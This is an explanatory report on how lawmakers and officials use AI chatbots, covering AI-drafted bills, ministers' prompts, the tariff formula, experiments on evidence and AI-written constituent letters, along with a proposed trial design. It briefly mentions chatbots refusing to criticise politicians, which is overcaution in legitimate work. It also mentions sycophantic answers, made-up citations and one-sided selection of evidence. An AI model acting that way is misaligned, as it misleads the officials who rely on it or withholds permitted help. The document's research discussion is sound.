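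*Lawmakers on Capitol Hill Are Learning to Love AI* (Larreal, 2026) describes how Senator Angus King of Maine consulted Claude on his phone during a hearing in April 2026. He wanted figures on wind and solar capacity before he questioned the energy secretary about cancelled projects. King said he trusted Claude for data but was careful with its analysis. That caution is sensible, but a correct capacity figure can also make wind power look more productive than it is, because capacity is the most a wind farm can produce and its actual output over a year is much lower.

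Many other members hardly use AI. Otterbein, Solender and Kight (2026) report in *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* that more than two dozen members of Congress and governors told them they had never used it or rarely did. One was Senator Roger Wicker, chair of the Armed Services Committee, who answered "Heavens no". Others used it often, including Representative Bobby Scott, 79, who said he used it every day. The reporters chose whom to ask, so these answers can't show what share of Congress uses AI.

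Some politicians who don't seek out AI encounter it anyway. Kentucky's governor, Andy Beshear, reads the AI summaries in Google's search results, and Senator Susan Collins said that AI occasionally pops up on her phone. Staff are probably a more important source of AI-written material. A member who has never opened a chatbot may still read a briefing that her staff generated with one, and may not think to check it as she would check a chatbot's answer.

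Some of their colleagues argue that lawmakers can't regulate AI well without using it, because they won't grasp how fast it is changing. Senator Tim Kaine replies that he has read a lot about AI and trusts his own judgement more than a chatbot's. Using a chatbot would help a member recognise invented facts or flattery, but a few good answers could make her too trusting. She would also learn little about how the company trains it or what its system prompt contains.

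### "Claude responded"

In the summer of 2026, the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill. Its summary began with a broken sentence, the time 11:25 AM and the words "Claude responded:". An aide had copied the chatbot's answer into the public record without deleting the surrounding text. Luna said this was no surprise, since most staff use AI. The Post found that no House rule forbids using it.

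The incident clearly shows that a chatbot's text ended up in an official document, but the document was only a summary. Luna said that AI had not written the amendment itself, according to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*. The summary doesn't show that Claude influenced what she wanted to change, but it does show that nobody read the first line carefully before submitting it. A wrong date or a slanted description would have been much harder to notice than a timestamp.

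### Drafts that reach the House's lawyers

Members of the House can send their bills to the Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose non-partisan lawyers turn policy ideas into legal text. In August 2026 Politico reported that congressional staff and outside groups were sending the office drafts written with Claude and ChatGPT. Politico interviewed eight people who work or have worked with the office, according to a summary in The Next Web. One of them, an anonymous technology adviser, said the lawyers spent longer repairing such drafts than they would have spent writing the bills themselves.

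The errors they described are small but can change what a law does. Wade Ballou, who led the office until 2024, said that AI struggles to tell whether a sum of money should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. A $1,000 credit cuts a tax bill by $1,000, while a $1,000 deduction saves someone taxed at 20 percent only $200. Another person gave the example of a bill that defined "state" as only the 50 states, which could exclude Washington DC and tribal nations from a programme. Drafts also cited the wrong statutes.

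A sponsor who meant to write a tax credit would presumably be glad to have a lawyer correct the mistake, but the lawyer can do so only if the sponsor knows what she wants. If an aide asked a chatbot for "help with childcare costs" and accepted a draft that created a tax deduction, which is worth nothing to families who owe no tax, the draft would contain a policy choice that nobody in the office had considered.

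Some accounts also use a striking figure for the office's workload. In Burke (2025), in *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, the head of the office told a House committee that requests for legislation had risen by 72 percent, from 3,271 to 5,623. This compared the first 60 days of the new Congress with the same days of the previous one, and Burke did not attribute the rise to AI. The Next Web points out that his testimony a year later gave a much smaller rise over 13 months, from 21,979 requests to 23,239, or 5.7 percent. The two sets of figures imply that requests fell after the first 60 days:

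- previous Congress: 21,979 − 3,271 = 18,708;
- new Congress: 23,239 − 5,623 = 17,616, or 5.8 percent fewer.

The number of bills was also growing long before chatbots became popular. Members introduced 6,536 bills in the Congress that ended in early 2017 and 9,709 in the one that ended in early 2023, weeks after ChatGPT appeared. The totals therefore don't show that AI has greatly increased the number of requests to the office. The workload could still be heavier if AI-written drafts take longer to fix. Burke told Congress in March 2026 that his office was "bracing for AI to expand our workload", and that text from outside, whether written by people or computers, often takes much longer to revise.

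The office may not catch every error. Burke's 2025 statement describes a new service in which the office's lawyers format text that a member's staff has already written but do not give it a legal review. This saves experienced drafters time, but an aide could also use the service to format a chatbot's draft. The bill would still face committees and votes, and most bills never become law.

The lawyers have a more reliable program of their own, the Comparative Print Suite, which shows how a bill would change existing law. It returns an error when it can't place a change with confidence. That is a useful model for other drafting tools because lawyers can see where to look, whereas a chatbot may make up a plausible citation.

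Politico found no entirely AI-written bill that had reached a vote in either chamber. Kingsland's ordinances are therefore a stronger example of surviving AI-written text than any documented in Congress. But AI could still matter in a bill it only partly wrote, because a single clause can matter a great deal. One House aide also told Politico that people tend not to admit using AI because it still feels taboo.

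### Ministers who think with a chatbot

Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, has given the best description of a minister using a chatbot to develop ideas. He told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends one to two hours a day with AI chatbots, mainly Claude, to structure his thoughts. He gives the chatbot unsorted ideas, asks it to organise them and add two or three more, thinks about the reply and then responds. He usually repeats this four or five times. When AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts under freedom of information rules, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister.

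Both statements could be true if the ministry counts these conversations as private. Marsh argues that treating them as private is hard to defend, because a digital minister's thinking about policy is part of his job. If only the finished memo counts as official, the public can't see the prompts or tell which ideas came from the minister and which from the chatbot. Even complete logs might not settle this, since after five rounds Wildberger himself may not remember who first suggested an idea.

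The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said in a speech that he had tried an AI tool on a pension law his government had already decided on. He was astonished by what it offered, including specific wording. His account doesn't show that any of this wording entered the law.

In Britain, the magazine New Scientist obtained seven questions that Peter Kyle asked ChatGPT while he was technology secretary. He asked which podcasts he should appear on, what "digital inclusion" means, and why small and medium-sized British businesses were slow to adopt AI. The last question is the most relevant to policy. It implies that adoption is too slow, and the company that makes ChatGPT would profit from faster adoption. ChatGPT could still have answered fairly, and the questions don't show whether Kyle acted on the answer. The government later rejected requests for broader sets of prompts as "vexatious".

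Swedish Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson told the business newspaper *Dagens Industri* in 2025 that he often used chatbots for a second opinion. This is sensible if he asks for objections to a plan, but a sycophantic model may just restate his own view in better prose.

Officials below ministerial level use similar tools. In the summer of 2025, the British government's own chatbot, Redbox, had more than 6,000 users, who sent 30,000 messages a week, or about five each. By October the government was closing it, partly because departments could now use Copilot. Tools that governments build may still depend on outside models. Redbox ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Switzerland's GovGPT runs on Meta's Llama. A government that builds its own tool on an outside model can protect its data better, but the tool still has much of that model's slant and many of its errors.

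### Did a chatbot set American tariffs?

In April 2025 the Trump administration announced tariffs on imports from most of the world, with some of the highest on very poor countries that buy few American goods. Observers soon worked out that most of the rates above the 10 percent minimum followed a simple formula:

tariff = ½ × (US imports from the country − US exports to it) ÷ US imports from it.

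Suppose a poor country sells the United States $100 million of clothing and buys $10 million of American goods. The $90 million difference is 90 percent of imports, and the formula halves that percentage to give a tariff of 45 percent. The country is too poor to buy much from America, but the formula treats the gap as unfair trade.

Observers then asked several chatbots how to set tariffs that would eliminate trade deficits, and got much the same formula. The answers included warnings that it was very simplistic. Marsh writes that the administration seems to have applied such an answer, but he acknowledges that this can't be proved.

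The administration published a longer version of the formula, with one term for how strongly imports respond to prices, set at 4, and another for how much of a tariff passes into prices, set at 0.25. These multiply to 1, so the formula reduces to the trade deficit divided by imports, which the administration then halved. This confirms the calculation but doesn't show where the formula came from. Dividing a deficit by imports is one of the simplest ways to tie a tariff to a deficit, and an official could have thought of it without a chatbot or found it in an older text that chatbots may also have learned from. The people who asked chatbots for a formula also did so after the announcement, when they already knew which one they were looking for.

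A calculation with invented numbers shows how much weight the match deserves. Before learning of it, someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that officials took their formula from a chatbot. She assumes that a chatbot would supply this formula 80 percent of the time, and that officials working without one would choose it 40 percent of the time. After the match, the chance that a chatbot was the source is

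(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.16 ÷ 0.48 ≈ 33 percent.

The match makes the chatbot explanation more probable, but still below 50%. Her estimate would be much higher if she thought officials would almost never choose the formula on their own, which may be why people who find the formula absurd also find the chatbot story convincing. A prompt or draft dated before the announcement would be much stronger evidence than the match. Even then, the chatbot would have supplied only the method, because the administration had already decided to use tariffs against trade deficits.

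### Signs that advice changes views

Penta's survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff is the closest thing to evidence that AI has changed views in Washington. Twenty-seven percent said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17 percent in 2025. According to Axios, this puts AI on a par with experts and web searches. Policymakers most often used it for background research (42 percent), writing and editing (40 percent) and brainstorming (34 percent).

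A source can inform someone's perspective by confirming it, so the 27 percent may include many people whose views never changed. Others may have changed their views without noticing, as most people did in the experiments with slanted writing suggestions. The survey also provides little evidence about elected representatives in particular. Congress has 535 voting members, so even if all of them had answered, about three quarters of respondents would have been staff or officials.

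News coverage can present a politician's use of a chatbot as evidence of its influence. Raw Story's *Tommy Tuberville asks ChatGPT how to vote during long Alabama drives* (2026) cites the Post's interview with the senator, but the Post reported only that he asks about health programmes. Tuberville said that the answers put him "on the right path", which suggests that he gives them some weight. Nobody has compared his views or votes before and after these conversations.

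### Rules that require human oversight

The rules in Congress have changed quickly. The House approved a paid version of ChatGPT for limited use in June 2023 (Roll Call's *Lawmakers wrestle with congressional use of AI amid rising risk of deepfakes* (2024)). By March 2024 it had barred staff from using Copilot (PYMNTS's *US House to Offer Microsoft Copilot to Members and Staffers*), but a year later it was buying licences. The Senate approved ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot in March 2026 but has not published comprehensive guidance (Slashdot's *ChatGPT, Other Chatbots Approved For Official Use In the Senate* (2026)). The table compares these rules with those for British and German government departments.

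| Rules | Use of AI | Human control |
|---|---|---|
| US House | Four chatbots allowed, but not for deepfakes, personnel decisions or sensitive data | AI may help draft a bill but may not finalise it |
| US Senate | Three chatbots allowed, more advanced tools barred | Largely up to each office |
| UK AI Playbook | Allowed with human control | "Meaningful human control at the right stages"; officials review and validate output |
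| German federal guidelines | Each authority decides which steps may use AI | Human oversight and traceable results |

The House and Senate allow different AI products. Claude is approved in the House but not in the Senate, so Senator King used an unapproved chatbot at his hearing, if asking a question on a phone counts as official use. A trainer quoted by the think tank AEI says that staff have had little training and are confused about which tools they may use and for what. *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that Senate offices also can't use the more advanced AI tools at the centre of the debate over regulation. This may protect sensitive data, but it also keeps senators and their staff from trying the systems they may soon regulate.

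Copilot also refuses to criticise parties or politicians. This prevents some misuse of a taxpayer-funded tool, but criticism is part of a legislator's job, and an aide who gets a refusal can easily ask another chatbot.

Enforcement is weak. House staff who break the rules could in theory lose their jobs or even go to prison, but nobody the Post asked knew of either chamber disciplining anyone. Most of the staff it interviewed didn't know the rules.

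Marsh mainly criticises official guidance for requiring human oversight without explaining what the human has to do. An official who skims a briefing and approves it has technically overseen it. Under the UK Playbook, officials should review AI output, but they can do this only if they can tell which parts came from AI. The German guidelines let each authority decide where AI would make its work impossible to trace. The House rule has a similar gap, because an aide who makes one trivial edit to a chatbot's draft could claim to have finalised the bill.

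To make oversight more specific, Marsh wants officials to show how they challenged or accepted the choices in an AI draft. For a briefing on rent control, an official could record which studies the chatbot cited, which ones she added after her own search, and why she kept its order of arguments. These records would take time to write, and offices use chatbots mainly to save time, so it would make sense to require them only for advice that may affect a decision.

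Senator Elissa Slotkin's office has one of the more specific AI policies. Her staff may use AI to speed up their work but not to produce final products such as speeches. They must take training, and the office checks on them unannounced. These checks could show whether staff follow the rules, but an aide can still adopt a chatbot's argument and write the speech in her own words.

### What the public will accept

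The British Conservative member of parliament Tom Tugendhat has criticised colleagues for drafting speeches with ChatGPT. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?*, however, reports from surveys in the UK and Japan that people are open to members of parliament using AI as a tool but strongly oppose letting machines make democratic decisions.

Most documented uses fall on the acceptable side of that line, because a person still casts the vote or signs the law. Some are harder to classify, such as when a subcommittee asks AI which witnesses to call or a minister asks it for two or three more ideas. A person still makes the decision, but the AI helps determine what that person considers. Voters might accept a chatbot that summarises a report but object to one that suggests the policy, even though both count as tools.

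Public attitudes may also affect how much politicians disclose. DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment suggests that voters may punish a member for consulting AI. A member who fears this has a reason to keep her use of chatbots private, even if she checks every answer.

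## Experiments with elected officials as subjects

A randomised experiment could show what politicians would have thought without a chatbot, which spending records and interviews can't. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned elected officials to receive an LLM's advice and then measured their views. The closest evidence is on how officials respond to ordinary research, AI-written summaries and machine-written letters.

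A trial under way in Sri Lanka is similar to an experiment on elected officials, but its participants are appointed. In *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use*, de Silva and colleagues (2026) registered a plan to give randomly chosen government officials an LLM that searches policy documents and evaluation reports, summarises them and shows its sources. The main outcomes are the officials' attitudes to evidence and their use of it, not their views on any policy. The plan first called for about 60 officials and later for 94. With 94, the trial can detect only effects of about 0.58 SD or more, well above the 0.36 SD effect that a single overt conversation about basic income had on American voters.

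### Strong evidence, weak evidence and party

Daniel Bergan and colleagues tested whether research changes elected officials' views on four policies. Their 232 subjects were local policymakers in the United States, including mayors, city council members, county commissioners and school board officials. The experiment, described in Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, did not involve AI. Two of the policies usually appeal to conservatives: stand-your-ground laws, which widen the right to use force in self-defence, and focused deterrence, a strategy for reducing crime. The other two, cash assistance and rent control, usually appeal to liberals.

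Each official read real evidence on two of the four policies. The evidence was randomly assigned to be either strong (several studies with large samples) or weak (one small study or an anecdote). On cash assistance, for example, the strong message cited scholarly reviews which found that American programmes were not associated with people working less, while the weak one cited a local news story about a small programme in Birmingham, Alabama.

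Strong evidence raised officials' support for a policy by about one point on a seven-point scale, and weak evidence barely changed it. One point on that scale is equivalent to about 17 points on a scale of 0 to 100. But the estimate for any single policy must be rough. If the researchers divided the officials evenly, about 58 read the strong message on each policy and about 58 read the weak one. Assuming a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two groups of that size has a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.7 points.

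The researchers conclude that the quality of the evidence mattered more than ideology, but most of their results on ideology concern how convincing officials found the evidence. Conservatives were more likely to find weak evidence on rent control convincing, but this difference disappeared when the evidence was strong. Even strong evidence on cash assistance persuaded them less. The article doesn't report how far each side moved on policies that its own party dislikes.

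Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, showed American local and state policymakers expert findings on three debates. Some findings were awkward for Republicans and others for Democrats. The officials' views moved towards the evidence whether or not it suited their party.

Research can also change what officials do. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments covering 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. The first involved 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors. The mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of evaluations and changed their beliefs when they saw them. In the second, telling mayors about research on reminder letters to taxpayers made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

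These results are encouraging for the use of evidence in politics, but they also show how an LLM could mislead a representative. The Brazilian mayors valued large studies more than small ones but didn't distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries, so a chatbot might persuade them too easily by citing a large, sound study from a very different country. And if officials respond to strong evidence on either side, a model could change their views without stating anything false by selecting strong studies from only one side.

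The source of evidence also affects whether politicians act on it. In *Ideological Alignment and Evidence-Based Policy Adoption*, García-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues had think tanks with opposite ideologies, major newspapers and a research institution tell local policymakers about the same inexpensive, non-ideological policy. Adoption was 65 percent higher when the sender shared the policymaker's ideology. If 10 in 100 councils adopted a policy after hearing about it from an opposing think tank, 16 or 17 would do so after hearing about it from an aligned one. Politicians may similarly trust a chatbot more when it seems to share their ideology than when it seems to oppose it, even if the answer is the same.

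### Summaries by experts, by AI, or by both

Policymakers seem to prefer AI summaries that experts have checked. Bazzoli and colleagues (2025), in *Policymaker Preferences for Scientific Evidence Synthesis*, registered an experiment in which Italian policymakers imagine they have three months and a fixed budget to develop a proposal. They make eight choices, each between two research summaries that differ in who produces them, what they cost and how long they take.

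| Producer | Cost | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | €1,000 to €4,000 | 2 weeks to 2 months |
| AI alone | €250 to €2,000 | 1 day to 2 weeks |
| AI, with experts reviewing the content | €500 to €3,000 | 1 week to 1 month |

Varying the price shows how much people value each method. If policymakers were equally likely to choose an AI summary at €500 and one reviewed by experts at €1,500, with the same delivery date, the review would be worth €1,000 to them. A random half of the participants were also told that researchers had validated the AI by comparing its summaries with those of human experts.

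Burlacu's abstract of the results in *GenAI* covers 813 policymakers. They strongly disliked summaries by AI alone, even after allowing for the savings in time and money. They preferred the reviewed AI summary to both alternatives, and were more willing to accept AI when told that the model had been validated. The effects were similar for politicians and administrators but varied with people's attitudes to AI. The abstract gives no effect sizes.

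The choices were hypothetical, and even the cheapest AI summary cost €250 and took a day, whereas a real chatbot answers in a minute, often for free. A policymaker who prefers summaries checked by an expert may still use an unchecked one when the committee meets that afternoon, so the experiment is better evidence of what policymakers would commission than of what they read.

Quality may also differ. *Government reveals AI vs human tests for policy reports* (PublicTechnology, 2025) describes a 2024 British test in which officials judged a human-written evidence review to be stronger than an AI-assisted first draft, though models have improved a great deal since then.

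Another experiment separated the quality of a text from what readers believed about its author. *Trust the messenger*, from the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), describes how more than 350 people, including policymakers and academics, read blog posts about IFPRI's research, some written by people and others by ChatGPT. In *Evaluating the efficacy and role of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policy making*, Breisinger and colleagues (2023) had planned to vary the real author and the stated author separately, so that some readers would get an AI text credited to researchers and others a human text credited partly to AI.

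*Man vs. machine*, by Breisinger, Karachiwalla and colleagues (2024), found that readers rated the AI posts lower even though they were better by objective measures. This penalty disappeared when readers learned that AI had written the posts. Neither the author nor the label affected how readers used the posts. In the registered plan, the label also said that researchers had reviewed and edited the text and took responsibility for it. If the final label kept this wording, readers were accepting the kind of reviewed AI summary that the Italian policymakers preferred, and the result doesn't show that they would accept unchecked AI text.

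### Letters from constituents who don't exist

LLM-written letters that appear to come from voters can mislead representatives who never consult an LLM. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether legislators would treat such letters as genuine. They describe the experiment in *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, published by Brookings. Students wrote letters from the left and the right on six issues, and GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, generated new ones based on them. The researchers emailed 32,398 letters to about 7,200 state legislators and compared how often the student-written and GPT-3 letters received replies.

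Machine-written letters got replies slightly less often than human-written ones, by about 2 percentage points overall. The reply rates were nearly the same on gun control and health policy. On education, the machine-written letters had a slightly higher reply rate, though the difference could be due to chance. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, their reply rate was about 4 points lower.

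A reply is an indirect measure of belief because some offices answer nearly every email, and staff may write the answer without the legislator seeing the letter. The experiment shows that offices treated machine-written letters almost the same as letters by students, but not that the machine-written letters changed anyone's position.

After the researchers revealed the experiment, some legislators explained what had made them suspicious, such as an email that began, "My name is Rebecca Johnson, and I am a single father". According to The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*, other legislators ignored writers who didn't say they lived in the district or whose names they didn't recognise. One legislator from a less affluent district said that his constituents "write like they talk", so formal letters looked wrong to him. The magazine and the Brookings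 account disagree about who wrote which of two sample letters, which suggests that the letters were hard to tell apart.

GPT-3 is now outdated, and current models would rarely make the mistake about the single father. They can also imitate plain speech and mention a local road or school if the sender provides it. Knowing constituents by name still helps, but only in a small district.

Machine-written letters can distort a representative's picture of public opinion even if their arguments don't convince her. A former congressman writing in The New Republic recalls that his briefing memos usually included a count of constituents' emails and calls about an upcoming vote. Suppose a legislator receives 50 genuine letters about a bill, 20 in favour and 30 against, and a campaign group then sends 100 machine-written letters in favour. Her count now shows 120 out of 150, or 80 percent, in favour,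 compared with 40 percent of the genuine letters. She may still think the bill is bad policy but vote for it because she believes her voters want it.

Mass campaigns used to be easier to spot because they sent the same text many times, but an LLM can word every message differently. Of the 21.7 million comments the US Federal Communications Commission received on its internet rules in 2017, only 6 percent were unique, and seven texts made up 38 percent of the total.

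Later research suggests that officials already discount messages that take little effort. In a national survey for *How Policymakers Evaluate Online versus Offline Constituent Messages*, Chen, Lee and Marble estimated that a message from 47 constituents online influenced American local policymakers as much as the same message from one constituent in person. This discounting offers some protection against generated messages, but a language model can now write 47 of them in minutes. If representatives respond by discounting written messages further, real constituents who can't attend a meeting will lose influence too.

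Kreps and Kriner are nevertheless optimistic. In *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (2023), Kreps says the move from letters to email was arguably a bigger change than the move from standard email templates to GPT-3, and that democratic institutions adapted to it. Kreps and Kriner recommend more town meetings and district polls, which are harder to flood with invented voters.

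### Are representatives easier or harder to influence than citizens?

Politicians' knowledge and confidence should make them harder to influence. *Representative policymakers?* (Brunetti and Pourieux, 2026) reports a behavioural experiment about setting tax rates. French politicians responded to information about what citizens wanted but often departed from those wishes, mostly because of their own beliefs. They were more confident in their beliefs than people outside politics were in theirs. Accounting for beliefs left only minor differences between the two groups. This suggests that politicians process information much as other people do but start from firmer opinions, which would protect them less on a subject they have never considered.

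Party commitments can also stop a representative from acting on evidence that she accepts. In *How to Increase Demand for Evidence in Policymaking*, Pereira and Zelizer (2026) surveyed 3,521 local politicians and found that the two main obstacles to using evidence were political incentives and limited knowledge of how to judge and apply it. In a trial with 150 politicians in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, a two-hour course improved their understanding of statistics and made them willing to pay more for evidence, but political constraints still affected how they used it. So even if a chatbot changed a representative's opinion, she might still vote the same way.

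Good staff can catch a chatbot's errors, but many legislators have few staff. The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is creeping into American lawmaking* (2026) describes Kent Roe, who is one of 70 members of South Dakota's House of Representatives and also works full-time as a farmland appraiser. The state has roughly 60 legislative staff, the fewest in the country, and Roe increasingly relies on AI to manage his workload. Startland News' *Kansas lawmakers tasking AI chatbots in the Statehouse* (2026) reports that a growing number of Kansas legislators use chatbots to keep up with increasingly fast sessions, and that no rules restrict this.

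Frequent use gives a model more chances to influence someone. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports a poll in which most of the 40 state legislators who responded used AI in their legislative work. The respondents were less than a third of Ohio's 132 legislators, and AI users may have been more likely to respond. Still, they differ from the voters in the eight-week experiment, whose conversations seldom touched on economic policy.

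Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, found that stories about AI's effects persuaded US state legislators as much as expert information did. But in Bergan's experiment, anecdotes hardly changed support for a policy. AI was a new subject for many legislators, and stories may do more to help people form an opinion than to change one they already hold.

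Representatives are probably harder to influence than citizens on issues that divide the parties. On a technical bill in a part-time legislature, they may be almost as easy to influence as citizens, or even easier, because they have to take a position quickly and may have nobody else to ask. An experiment would need to include both kinds of issue to test this.

### A trial that researchers could run

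Such an experiment could be a 20-minute online exercise for local and state representatives. In Pereira and Zelizer's study, politicians signed up for a date without knowing whether they would get the course on evidence or a placebo course on citizens' assemblies. Inviting representatives to an exercise on "preparing for a policy decision" would similarly avoid attracting only people who like AI.

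Participants would rate two proposals from 0 to 100. One would be familiar and partisan, and the other would be technical, such as safety distances for battery storage sites. The researchers would then randomly assign participants to three groups. One group would discuss the proposals with an ordinary chatbot, another would read a briefing by non-partisan researchers, and a control group would use the chatbot to plan a public meeting. The briefing is necessary because any good information might change opinions, and the experiment is meant to measure the additional effect of a chatbot.

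The main outcome would be the change in support for the technical proposal, measured immediately and again after a month. Because opinions and actions can differ, participants would also write a recommendation to their council or party. *No Representation Without Information* used a similar outcome with 653 local politicians in Pakistan. Two thirds of them received information about citizens' preferences, and the study then measured what the politicians recommended to their party leaders.

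The number of participants depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. A standard formula gives

officials per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (effect in SD)² ≈ 15.7 ÷ (effect in SD)².

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. The factor of 2 accounts for the uncertainty in both groups' averages. Asking for opinions beforehand reduces the number of participants needed, because researchers can account for differences that already existed. If earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.7, the researchers need only 51 percent as many people (1 − 0.7² = 0.51). The table uses effects from the experiments on American voters by Velez and colleagues.

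| Effect to detect | SD | Officials per group | With earlier opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overt conversation | 0.36 | 121 | 62 |
| One-sided assistant on a topic that users raised | 0.17 | 543 | 277 |
| Eight weeks of covert remarks | 0.034 | about 13,600 | about 6,900 |

The sample size in the middle row is a reasonable target. Three groups of 277 make 831 officials, about as many as took part in the Italian study, whose contact list of 13,000 implies a response rate of about 6 percent. Bergan's 232 participants came from a list of more than 15,000, or about 1.5 percent if everyone on it received an invitation. At those rates, the trial would need between 13,000 and 54,000 invitations. With 831 people, it could compare the chatbot and the briefing with the control group, but it would probably not detect a small difference between the chatbot and the briefing. The sample size in the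 last row isn't feasible for state legislators, since two groups would need nearly twice as many legislators as Kreps and Kriner wrote to.

Officials who reply may also differ from those who don't. *A National Survey of State Legislators' Views on Health Infrastructure*, a randomised survey experiment, assigns legislators to different methods of outreach and plans to adjust its estimates for non-response. A trial of chatbots could also vary its outreach and make this adjustment.

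Members of the same council might discuss the exercise, so it would be safer to assign whole councils to a group than to assign members individually. But colleagues tend to give similar answers, so each additional member adds less information. With five members per council and a correlation of 0.1 between colleagues' answers, the required number of members rises by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4, from 277 to 388 per group. Assigning whole councils would also let researchers study the effect of sharing an adviser. They could give some councils one model and others several, then count how often members repeat the same mistake.

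Testing a deliberately slanted assistant would be harder to justify, because a misled representative may make decisions for people who never agreed to take part. Researchers could choose proposals that no participant's council is about to consider, and give everyone a balanced briefing before they leave. They could also warn participants that the assistant may favour one side, but the trial might then underestimate the effect of a hidden slant, because warnings of partisan bias reduced persuasion among citizens by up to 28 percent.
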